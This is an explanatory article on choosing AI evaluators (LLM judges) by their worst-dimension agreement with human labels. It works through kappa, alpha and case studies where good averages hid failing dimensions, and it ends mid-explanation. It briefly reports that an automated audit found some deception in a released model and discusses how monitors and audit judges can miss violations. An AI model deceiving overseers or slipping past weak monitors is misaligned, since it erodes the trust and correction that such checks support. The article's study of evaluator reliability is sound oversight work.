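# Selecting AI evaluators by worst-dimension reliability rather than average agreement

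## What an AI evaluator is and what it means for one to be reliable

An AI evaluator is an AI model that scores, compares or flags the outputs of other AI models. Researchers also call it a judge or an autograder, or an "LLM-as-a-judge" because it is nearly always a large language model (LLM). It stands in for human graders, who are slow and expensive. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* compared five ways of building an evaluator and found that a single plain rubric worked best. In several cases, this method matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost.

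Testers usually choose an AI evaluator by mean agreement. They collect human verdicts on a sample of outputs, compute how often each candidate model agrees with them, and choose the one with the highest average. In worst-dimension selection, they instead score each candidate separately on every dimension and choose the one whose lowest score is highest. A dimension is a property the evaluator will have to grade, such as factual accuracy or adequacy of warnings. The two methods can select different evaluators from the same data.

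### From input to verdict

An AI evaluator includes a model, a prompt, a rubric (the written criteria the model applies), settings such as the randomness of the model's replies, and an output parser, the code that extracts the verdict from the reply. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple evaluator that grades answers to factual questions. The model receives the question, the answer and a correct reference answer, and returns 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match. A program runs this twice, swapping the order of the two answers, then divides each score by four and averages the results.

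Changing the prompt alone can make a large difference to an evaluator's reliability. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grade answers to ten maths questions, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem on its own first and put that solution into the grading prompt, failures fell to 3 of 20. A test result therefore applies to the whole evaluator, including its prompt, and changing the prompt creates a new evaluator to test.

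Evaluators come in three forms. A scoring evaluator, like the one Han and colleagues describe, gives a single output a number or a grade. A comparing evaluator picks the better of two outputs for the same question or declares a tie. Comparison can pick up small differences that separate scores miss, but as Zheng and colleagues note, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so eleven systems make 55 pairs per question. A flagging evaluator answers yes or no to whether an output breaks a rule. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026), for example, evaluators check chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis against seven criteria, including whether the reply validates a delusion and whether it fails to refer the user to care.

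Much grading doesn't need an AI evaluator. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, recommends ordinary code wherever code can do the check, for instance by running a program's tests. Code is fast and reproducible, but it rejects valid answers that depart from the expected pattern. Model-based graders can handle open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human judgments. AI evaluators are therefore left with the tasks that have no mechanical check, which also makes their mistakes hard to notice.

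### Where the verdicts go

Much of what AI evaluators do is grade benchmarks. When a benchmark's questions are open-ended, a program can't match responses to an answer key, so an evaluator marks them instead. A leaderboard then ranks models by those marks, so grading errors can put models in the wrong order.

An evaluator's reliability matters more when its verdicts become training rewards. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) lists training reward models among the main uses of LLM judges. A reward model scores another model's outputs during training, and that model shifts towards whatever scores well. If the grader cannot tell a useful warning from an empty one, training does not push the model towards useful ones.

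Evaluators also supply evidence for release decisions. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5. In the September system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Mythos 5.1, it reported that the model had regressed slightly on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, one model probes the model being tested in 2,300 simulated sessions, and a separate judge model scores the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. Each dimension requires its own grading ability, and the judge may be better at some than others.

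Monitoring is the remaining high-stakes use. An April 2026 system card from Anthropic covers automated offline monitoring of a model's pilot use and monitoring of its behaviour during training. If the monitor misses a violation, a human might never review the case.

### Measures of agreement

Testers check an evaluator against reference labels, which are human or verified verdicts on a sample of outputs. The simplest measure is accuracy, or percent agreement, which is the share of outputs on which the evaluator's verdict matches the label. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, lists agreement rate, correlation and Cohen's kappa as the widely reported measures.

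Correlation suits numerical scores. If x is the evaluator's score for an output and y the human score, Pearson's r is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. It equals 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Because the formula subtracts each grader's own average, a constant error drops out: an evaluator that marks every answer 30 points too low can still reach r = 1. Han and colleagues took this seriously enough to test 54 models twice. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 also agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, or better.

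For that second test they used Cohen's kappa, which deals with a weakness of percent agreement. Two graders who hand out labels without reading anything will still agree some of the time. Kappa subtracts that:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of agreements and Pₑ is the share that chance would produce. Multiplying the two graders' frequencies for each label and adding up the products gives Pₑ. Suppose a human and an evaluator each call 80 of 100 answers acceptable and 20 unacceptable, and they agree on 84 answers. Pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, or half of the possible improvement on chance. Kappa was also well below raw agreement in Yagubyan's experiment, where the two judges agreed with each other on 76% of questions, for a kappa of 0.51.

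By a common convention, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found values from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten healthcare studies that reported kappa. Weighted kappa, used for graded scales, penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Kappa is also hard to interpret when one label is rare, which is a problem for flagging evaluators.

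Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders and tolerates missing labels:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if labels were assigned to outputs at random. The tester chooses how much each kind of mismatch counts, so the same formula works for yes/no labels and graded scales. It is most useful for checking agreement among the human labels before anyone compares a model with them. In Han and colleagues' work, three annotators labelled 1,994 answers, with an alpha of 0.79.

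Labels can be far worse than that. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students rated a model's reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and their alpha was 0.09. Three evaluators built on leading models agreed only weakly with the students' ratings, which the paper gives as a reason not to replace people with them. No evaluator could agree closely with three people who agree so little with each other, so the comparison cannot show whose grading was at fault, though the paper's conclusion may still be right.

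### Agreement with itself, agreement with people

Self-consistency is an evaluator's agreement with itself when it judges the same content again or in a different form. Measuring it requires no human labels, so it is tempting to use it in their place.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compares scores from nine people and two small open-weight models, which rated 300 responses from 0 to 100. Each model rated every response three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of responses, but its scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275. Qwen2.5 7B was less consistent, at 92.3%, but correlated better with the human average, at 0.340. Disagreement among the humans does not explain these low correlations, since pairs of annotators correlated at 0.967 on average. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. Both models are small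 and dated, and the responses came from a version of GPT-2, so the numbers are a poor guide to current evaluators. Still, any model can be consistent without being accurate, because it can repeat the same error every time.

Inconsistency limits agreement, because an evaluator that reverses its verdict on a case whose label stays the same must be wrong part of the time. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. The median question had a rate of 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, but the rate exceeded 20% on 28% of questions and reached 56% on one. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the reversals may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. Yagubyan also deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, and verdicts on easier pairs would probably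 flip less.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, base the order of their tests on this relation. They first check whether an evaluator's measurements stay stable under trivial changes to its prompt, such as typos and extra line breaks, and compare it with humans only if it passes.

Agreement between evaluators cannot replace human labels either. Tiwari's two judges correlated with each other at 0.531, well above either one's correlation with the annotators. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, developed a procedure for narrowing down candidate judges before any expert grading. They caution that judges with a shared bias can agree and be wrong, and that only independent expert grading can show whether their scores track expert judgement.

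### The 80% figure

The practice of using one average to show that an evaluator is reliable goes back to the paper by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, coding and maths, and had six models answer them. Then they asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose the better of two answers, and collected about 3,000 votes. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 81% of the time, and the result became known as "over 80% agreement".

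Those figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With both included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. GPT-4 matches the humans on either count, so the claim of parity is more robust than the 80% figure. Agreement also rose from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality.

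Zheng and colleagues wrote that they had largely neglected safety. They had also combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single metric, and suggested separating the three in later work. Their figure nonetheless became the standard justification for using a language model as a judge. In October 2026, DeShong and colleagues still cited it as background in a study of software that coaches dental hygiene students.

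### Choosing between candidates

*GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li et al., 2026) shows how a careful team ordinarily picks its grader. The benchmark tests whether models can predict and explain how groups of people behave, for example when a meeting approves a plan that everyone present privately doubts. Five of its seven levels are multiple choice. The other two require written answers, one about how a group's structure constrains its members and the other about why the collective outcome came about. An evaluator scores these from 0 to 100 against answers written by experts. To choose the evaluator, the team had experts score 100 responses blind and computed how well each candidate's scores correlated with theirs. GPT-5 reached 0.76, Qwen3-Max 0.71 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.68, so the team chose GPT-5. It scored 7,920 written answers, 720 from each of eleven models.

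This is more checking than many evaluators get. But the single correlation covers both written levels, so it might not show that a grader is good at one and poor at the other. It also would not reveal leniency. The margin over the two rivals is thin, since a rough 95% interval around 0.76 with 100 responses runs from 0.66 to 0.83, which includes both rivals' correlations. GPT-5 was also one of the models under test, and Tang and colleagues concede that some preference for its own style may remain, although Gemini 3 Pro outscored it on both written levels.

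An evaluator's reliability can be checked on each dimension separately. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa against expert labels for each of the three properties its judges score: 0.77 for memorization, 0.82 for validity and 0.84 for structure. Each falls within the range of kappas between pairs of human experts for that property, though the value for validity is at the bottom of its range.

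Those three scores are close together, so averaging them would have done little harm. To see what happens when scores differ more, suppose a tester measures two graders on four dimensions and expresses each result as a kappa.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Grader B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.825 | 0.45 |

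With equal weights, B has a higher average than A but a lower score on its worst dimension. If the fourth dimension counts for more than 30% of the total, A has the higher average too. Anthropic's guide describes a similar choice in grading a single task, where a team can require either that the combined score reach a threshold or that every grader pass. Formal rules exist for ranking candidates, but the choice also depends on how people will use the verdicts on the fourth dimension, which no rule can determine.

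If that dimension is prose style, and readers consult the leaderboard for factual accuracy, B is the better grader, and choosing A means less accurate grades on everything those readers care about. If it is adequacy of warnings, and the evaluator decides which medical answers reach patients without further review, A is much safer. But if a pharmacist reads every warning anyway, B is again the better choice, because nobody relies on its verdicts on that dimension.

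## Cases in which a good average hid a failing dimension

Researchers have tested evaluators much like grader B, which have good averages but fail on one or more dimensions. The strength of the evidence depends on what the evaluators were compared with. Some researchers used human labels or the labels that came with a benchmark. Others have weaker evidence because they compared the evaluator only with another model, or with its own verdicts on a translation of the same text.

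### Precise instructions

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) test evaluators that compare pairs of answers. Each evaluator must pass two gates, whatever its other scores are. In the first, it receives two identical copies of an answer and should call a tie. Any other verdict is "dark current", named after the signal a light sensor produces in darkness. The evaluator passes if the upper confidence bound on how often it prefers one copy is below 5%. In the second, it receives a better and a worse answer to the same request and must choose the better one. Ties and unreadable replies count as failures, and the lower confidence bound on its success rate must be at least 75%.

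An evaluator that calls every pair a tie would pass the identical-answer gate and be useless. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, came close to this in a test on 102 tasks. It never preferred one of two identical answers, but under a strict rubric it picked the better answer only 59% of the time. Under a neutral rubric, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b picked the better answer 89% of the time, but it preferred one of two identical answers on two of the 102 tasks, which put the upper bound on its rate of this error at 6%.

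Usami and colleagues then ran a larger test on 485 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for models that score answers. The evaluator was a compressed copy of Qwen3.5-35B. Under the neutral rubric, it was to select whichever answer better met the user's request. Under the strict rubric, it could choose only when one answer had a "material quality advantage" and was to treat small differences in wording as a tie. The evaluator saw each real pair in both orders, for 970 calls per rubric.

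This evaluator passed both gates under both rubrics. It never preferred one of two identical answers, and it chose correctly in 836 of 970 calls (86%) with the neutral rubric and 773 (80%) with the strict one. But on the 77 tasks that tested precise instruction following (obeying exact constraints, such as a ban on a particular letter), it chose correctly in 91 of 154 calls (59%) with the neutral rubric and 58 (38%) with the strict one.

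Random guessing would score higher than 38%, but it never produces ties, which count as failures here. In the 102-task test, the strict rubric raised Qwen2.5-32B's ties from 1 to 67 in 204 calls and cut its wrong choices from 35 to 16. The same may have happened with precise instructions, since two answers that differ by one broken constraint can seem to differ only slightly in wording. Ties are fairly harmless if a person reviews them, but much worse if a program needs a winner from every pair.

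Here Usami and colleagues used the benchmark's own labels as the reference, not human preferences they had collected. They caution that the subset rates are descriptive, because they computed no intervals and ran no tests for individual subsets. If each task is counted once, a rough 95% interval around the 38% runs from 27% to 48%. Even the top of that range is far below the overall 80%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

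Pooling can also make an evaluator look worse than it is. In a smaller experiment by the same team, Llama-3.1-8B preferred one of two identical answers in 80 of 120 calls. In all 80, the answers were empty or contained only spaces. It declared a tie in all 40 calls with real text. A tester who saw only the pooled rate of 67% might reject the model for a fault that matters only if blank answers can reach it.

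### Safety criteria in six languages

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges give the same verdict on the same text in different languages. They had GPT-4o-mini respond to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 requests concerning violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. They then translated every request and response from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judge models answered six yes-or-no questions about each response: whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings and took account of cultural cues.

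The table gives each judge's self-consistency across the six languages on the violence requests, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Each mean is the simple average of the six published values.

| Judge | Mean alpha | Lowest alpha | Criterion with the lowest alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.90 | 0.79 | Safety |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.76 | 0.50 | Safety |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.74 | 0.02 | Cultural sensitivity |
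| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.74 | 0.17 | Cultural sensitivity |
| Command A | 0.69 | 0.37 | Safety |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.20 | Explanation |

GPT-4o-mini and Gemma have nearly the same mean, but Gemma's verdicts on cultural sensitivity agreed across languages barely more than they would by chance. Command A has a lower mean than Gemma or Gemini but a higher minimum than either.

Percent agreement would have hidden Gemma's problem even more. Gemma's verdicts on cultural sensitivity matched across languages 77% of the time, which sounds tolerable. Its average over the six criteria was 93%, compared with 90% for GPT-4o-mini, so a tester choosing by average percent agreement would have preferred Gemma.

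Nobody labelled the responses, so none of these figures measures correctness. On the advice requests, GPT-4o-mini gave every response the same safety verdict in every language, so its raw agreement was 100% and its alpha was undefined. Neither figure shows whether it can tell a safe response from an unsafe one. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other judges, called most of these responses unsafe. Alpha for safety between judges was slightly below zero in all six languages, so they can't all have been applying the same standard correctly. A panel of these judges would have the same disagreement.

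Llama-3.3-70B looks sound on all six criteria only for violence. On the advice requests, its alpha for cultural sensitivity was 0.09, even though its verdicts matched 96% of the time. The low alpha may partly reflect how seldom it used one of the two labels, so a tester has little evidence that it would recognise the rare cases.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini's verdicts on the English and Hindi advice, which gives better evidence of actual error than the alphas do. In one example, Gemini marked a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked a warning, but marked the English original safe although it lacked the same warning. Gemini was generally better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing omissions, which is a serious weakness in an evaluator that has to check whether warnings are adequate.

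### Rare reasoning errors

*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) tested whether quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, changes how a model reasons even when its accuracy holds up. The study used Llama-3.3-70B as a judge to sort 30,000 samples of model reasoning by type of error. As a check, a second judge model sorted 600 outputs and agreed with the first on 71.3% of them. The table breaks down this agreement by category. Its last column comes from a separate set of 300 outputs that two people labelled independently.

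| Category | Description | Outputs | Agreement between judges | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | Correct answer with every step shown | 227 | 90.3% | 0.85 |
| Hollow convergence | Correct answer with steps missing or unverifiable | 73 | 82.2% | 0.72 |
| Shortcut collapse | Wrong answer after skipping required steps | 155 | 80.6% | 1.00 |
| Premise hijacking | Wrong answer from good reasoning on a false assumption | 85 | 38.8% | 1.00 |
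| Overcounting | Correct intermediate result spoiled by needless extra steps | 13 | 7.7% | 1.00 |
| Confidence snowballing | Early error carried through otherwise correct steps | 36 | 0% | 1.00 |

The three categories with the best agreement contain 455 of the 589 outputs in the table. The unweighted average of the six categories' rates is only 50%.

Vague categories probably don't explain the judges' failures, because the two human labelers never disagreed about snowballing, overcounting or premise hijacking. All 21 of their disagreements were about whether a correct answer showed enough of its working. Oladri and colleagues write that agreement between the judges followed the human pattern, but their own figures show nearly the reverse. A tester who used human disagreement to find the judges' weak categories would have picked the wrong ones.

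People and LLM judges sometimes have trouble with the same criterion. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), twelve people rated 24 explanations of why a program had failed. The judges tracked these ratings well on criteria about causes and fixes but less well on brevity. The people were never unanimous about brevity, so part of the judges' apparent weakness on it may come from disagreement among the human raters.

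In the quantization experiment the reference is another model, so an agreement of 0% means that at least one judge was wrong about each of the 36 snowballing outputs, but not which one. This affects one of the main findings, that when Oladri and colleagues stored Llama 3.2-3B's weights in four bits, snowballing fell from 15.8% of the model's wrong answers to 0.2% and shortcut collapse rose from 44% to 78%. They treat the rise as the firmer result and call the fall suggestive until people have labelled more cases. That seems right, because even if every supposed case of snowballing was really a shortcut, the share of shortcuts would still have risen from about 60% to 78%.

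### Creative writing

Evaluators score lowest against human labels on creative writing. *JudgeBreak* is a benchmark of 95 evaluation settings that cover summarization, safety, ten languages and 33 writing genres. It measures how often an evaluator picks the better of two texts, so guessing would score about 50%. The best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge averages 70.1%. On expert-annotated creative writing, reward models score between 11% and 15% and prefer the worse text on all 14 dimensions.

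The 70.1% may not belong to the same reward models that did so badly on creative writing, so this isn't a clean case of one evaluator's average hiding its own failure. It does show how badly an evaluator can fail on one dimension. Reversing the verdicts of a reward model that is right 11% of the time would make it right 89% of the time, so its scores track a real difference between the texts but reward the wrong side of it. A developer who trained a writing model on those scores would push it towards prose that experts dislike. A simple classifier that reads the internal states of another model, Qwen3-32B, reached 96% on the expert annotations, so noisy labels don't explain the result.

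The failure was in a slice, a subset of cases that share a feature, in this case the kind of text. All 14 dimensions failed together, so looking for one weak criterion would not have found the problem. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Human raters found stories by people and by AI models largely indistinguishable in quality, with significant differences on only two of eleven dimensions. An LLM judge's scores differed significantly from the human raters' scores on all eleven. The judge gave every AI-written story a perfect mark on several dimensions, including originality, and marked the human-written stories lower. A tester who tried this judge only on AI-written stories would see high marks throughout and no sign of its preference for them.

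*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, tests reward models on 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese across eight genres. The pairs are matched for correctness and screened for large differences in length, and trained annotators supplied the preferences. Two of the models have almost the same average accuracy in English, 62.6% for RM-Mistral-7B and 62.5% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B. But RM-Mistral's lowest genre score is 44.8%, on role-playing, while the other model's is 52.2%, on scriptwriting.

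RM-R1-DeepSeek wins by the worst-dimension rule, but the evidence is weak. Every English role-playing score is a multiple of one twenty-ninth, so the genre probably has only 29 pairs, of which RM-Mistral got 13 right. A rough 95% interval for its accuracy there is 28% to 62%, and the upper end is just below its average. With eight small genres, one will look poor by luck. RM-Mistral would also be the better choice for grading scripts, on which it scored 78.3%.

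A third reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, is the clear choice. It averages 81.8% in English, and its lowest score, 65.5%, is higher than both other models' averages.

### How much one dimension moves the average

The arithmetic behind these cases is simple. Let w be the share of the average that a weak dimension supplies, s the evaluator's score on it, and r its score on everything else. Then

overall score = r − w(r − s)

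In the 485-task test, 154 of the evaluator's calls (15.9%) were on precise instructions. With the strict rubric, it scored 37.7% on these and 87.6% on the rest. This 50-point gap lowered the overall score by only 8 points, to 79.7%. With the neutral rubric, the evaluator could have got all 154 wrong and still averaged 76.8%, which is above the 75% mark if sampling error is ignored.

The weights usually reflect how someone assembled the test. Usami and colleagues kept the tasks that survived their filters, which left 159 on factuality and 41 on maths, and they state that this mixture doesn't represent how often each kind of task occurs in use. Weighting the six subsets equally doesn't solve the problem, because the evaluator did well on some of the small ones and the strict-rubric average rises to 81.7%. Equal weighting revealed more in the quantization experiment, where it cut agreement from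 71% to 50%, but half of the categories had failed in that case. With Gemma-3-27B, every criterion already counted equally, and a near-zero alpha on one of them lowered the mean only from 0.89 to 0.74.

Easy criteria can raise an average just as common cases can. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) isolates this effect by varying only the rubric. Five judge models and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the judges' correlation with the people was 0.42, or 88% of the correlation among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, the judges reached only 58% and 66% of the human level. These percentages account for people also agreeing less on subjective matters, so noisier labels alone don't explain the drop. The same judges will therefore get a higher average on a test with many criteria like task quality and few subjective ones.

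### An evaluation in which every dimension held up

The average hides nothing important in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, where judges grade formulas that models propose for scientific data, because the three kappas are closely matched. Five researchers labelled 135 submissions for each score without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model that wrote the formula. The sample included 15 submissions from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's score levels. This sampling makes the kappas more convincing because a large group of easy verdicts couldn't account for the agreement.

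Agreement was weaker on the five-level score for structure, where the judge matched the experts' label exactly on only 66.7% of submissions, though it was within one level on 98.5%. The kappa of 0.84 counts near misses as partial agreement. That suits a leaderboard, which averages many scores, but it would be too lenient if a single level decided whether a formula passed.

These judges had unusually well-defined tasks. To grade structure, the judge compares a submitted formula with the known answer. To grade validity, it goes through a checklist, with items such as whether the formula ever gives a negative value, and it can run the formula to find out. Judges of cultural sensitivity or creative writing have no such aids, which probably explains much of the difference, although nobody tested the same judges without them. The results are also reported for each type of score but not for each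 of the six scientific disciplines, and about 22 submissions per discipline for each score are too few to rule out a discipline in which the judges do badly.

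## Choosing the dimensions to test and the human labels to test against

A tester can find a failing dimension only by measuring it. If the list of dimensions omits adequacy of warnings, an evaluator that cannot judge warnings may still get an excellent worst-dimension score. The human labels need as much care as the list, because a low score sometimes reflects a criterion that people also disagree on.

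### From the decision to the list

The tester chooses dimensions based on the decision that the evaluator's verdicts will inform. Suppose a health service wants an evaluator to decide which chatbot answers about medicines reach patients without human review. The tester first lists the mistakes that would make that decision worse. The evaluator might pass an answer that gives the wrong dose or omits a dangerous interaction, or it might block so many sound answers that staff still have to read everything. The tester therefore includes accuracy of doses and adequacy of warnings, and counts both wrongly passed and wrongly blocked answers. The tester leaves out prose style because a wrong verdict on style would not change which answers go out.

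Next, the tester works out where each mistake is most likely or would do the most harm. The tester turns those circumstances into slices, such as questions about children, answers in Hindi or answers from a newly released chatbot.

To screen judges for a dental hygiene coach, DeShong and colleagues similarly start by working out what the application needs and which parts of that a judge can score. They keep a criterion only if a rubric can define it, and they leave checks against known facts to ordinary code.

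### How long the list should be

Testing too few dimensions can hide a weakness, just as a single average can. The evaluator that chose correctly 80% of the time overall but only 38% of the time on precise instructions would look fine if answer quality were the only dimension tested.

Testing too many dimensions leaves too few human labels for each. Suppose a tester can collect 600 labels and an evaluator agrees with 80% of them. With four dimensions, each gets 150 labels and a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. If the tester also splits each dimension by six languages, each of the 24 cells gets 25 labels and the margin grows to 16 points. The lowest of 24 such scores could easily be low by chance.

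*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, pooled grades from civil, public and criminal law when comparing its AI judge with human reviewers, because splitting them would have left each reviewer with only three to seven solutions per area. That was reasonable, but it leaves open whether the judge is poor at one of the areas.

Irrelevant dimensions cause a different problem, because a judge's worst score can come from one of them. The BenGER judge scores ten criteria, and the seven that follow the steps of a legal argument carry 90 of the 100 points. Ranking the AI systems on those seven alone gives the same order as the full rubric. But the judge agreed least with human reviewers on two of the other three, formal correctness and terminology. If a tester kept these two on the list, they could determine every judge's worst-dimension score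 while having almost no effect on the leaderboard.

The tester should fix the list of dimensions before seeing any results. Otherwise they can easily find a reason to drop the dimension on which a favourite candidate did badly, or keep dividing the data until a rival looks weak somewhere. At the usual 5% significance level, someone who checks 20 independent slices of a sound evaluator has a 64% chance of finding at least one spurious failure.

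For *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) recorded their hypotheses, measures and selection rules under version control before running their evaluation, and they extracted the human labels for the evaluation cases only after sealing the final plan. A rehearsal had shown that one selection rule would pick nearly every clause of their rubrics, so they changed it and logged the change. They also loosened one of the entry checks for judges after a judge had given a good and a bad item the same score. Such changes need not undermine a plan if readers can see when and why the researchers made them.

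### Slices that nobody thought to name

Some failures occur on dimensions that the tester did not think to list. The simplest way to find them is to read the cases where the evaluator disagrees with the labels and look for common features. With more cases, the tester can group cases with similar meanings and compare error rates between groups, or fit a small decision tree that predicts errors from features such as length, topic and source.

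Before any human labels exist, disagreement between judges can help identify which dimensions to test. Han and Kim had five judges give a verdict on each part of a rubric, then ranked the parts by how often pairs of judges differed. This method finds contested criteria with little effort, but it misses errors that all the judges make.

The automatic methods can also fail to find useful patterns. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) looks for patterns in doctors' disagreements about answers in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. The benchmark's own category labels did not help, and none of 300 comparisons between medical specialties showed a significant difference. A predictor based on surface features scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and one based on embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) scored 0.485. A tester would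 use the same tools to look for patterns in an evaluator's errors, though this study tested them only on disagreements between doctors.

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But these problems explained only about 3% of the variance, so a tester who finds no bad slice this way can't conclude that none exists.

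Any slice the search finds needs a second test on fresh cases, because the tester picked it for its poor results. The fresh cases should also come from different source material. Han and Kim split their data by article or conversation, so that no text appeared in both the development and evaluation sets.

### A separate human bar for each dimension

People agree more on some criteria than on others, and an evaluator's score on a criterion means little until the tester knows how well people agree on it. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, five LLM judges and three people scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, and agreement among the people varied by rubric. Each figure in the table is an average correlation between pairs of raters.

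| Rubric | Person with person | Judge with judge | Judge with person | Judge–person as share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |

If a tester required a correlation of 0.40 on every rubric, people would fail two of the three. Part of the judges' low score on hallucinations is therefore due to the criterion itself, but the judges also fall further below the human score on hallucinations (by 0.125) than on task quality (by 0.056).

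Judges and people must also be measured against the same target. An average of several raters is easier to agree with than a single rater because it is less noisy. In the Microsoft paper, the judges' correlation on task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519 when they were compared with the average of all three people. The higher figure exceeds the human correlation of 0.474 only because each person was compared with a single colleague. The fair method is to hold out one person and compare both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. On this test, the best judge did slightly better than the held-out person on task quality, but every judge did worse on the other two rubrics.

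More judges would not necessarily help. Averaging two judges' scores was enough to reach the human bar on task quality, but on the other two rubrics, the gain from each added judge shrank so quickly that, by the paper's extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would not reach it.

It is possible to get some warning of this from the human labels alone. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure how much of the variation in the ratings lies along each independent pattern, then

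d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

gives the effective number of patterns. With three raters it can't exceed 3. It came to about 2.1 on task quality and 2.4 on the other two rubrics, so it separated them before any judge had run. However, it did not predict which of the harder cases would be worst, and all the evidence for the easier kind comes from one rubric.

These comparisons require several people to label the same cases and the tester to record who gave each label. The paper also uses a set of health questions with labels from 15 annotators, pooled without names. The judges' average correlation with those labels was only 0.09, and nobody can tell how much of the weak correlation is due to the annotators rather than the judges.

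A separate threshold for each criterion can still be too coarse. In the HealthBench data, the criterion accounts for 15.8% of the variance in doctors' verdicts on whether an answer met it, and the doctor accounts for 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% comes from the individual case. The criterion accounts for even less of the variance in disagreement, between 3.6% and 6.9%. Having several doctors label each case is therefore better than using one agreement figure per criterion from an earlier study.

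Han and Kim compared five recent judges with the majority verdict of HealthBench's physicians. They used macro F1, which averages the scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. The judges scored 0.619 with the benchmark's official grading prompt, the lowest of the six versions tried and 0.062 below their score with the plain guideline. Han and Kim left out cases where the physicians tied, and they reported one figure across all medical themes. For example, a judge could reach that figure and still be much worse at grading emergencies than routine questions.

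### Can the model replace one of the raters?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a yes-or-no test of whether a model represents a group of human raters as well as a member of the group does. The test requires at least three people, preferably experts, to label the same set of cases, usually 50 to 100.

The tester leaves out one rater and, for each case, counts how many of the remaining raters agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out. Suppose two people call an answer safe, a third calls it unsafe, and the model calls it safe. If the tester leaves out the third person, the model agrees with both remaining raters and the third person agrees with neither, so the model does better. If the tester leaves out either of the others, the model and that person each agree with one remaining rater, so they tie.

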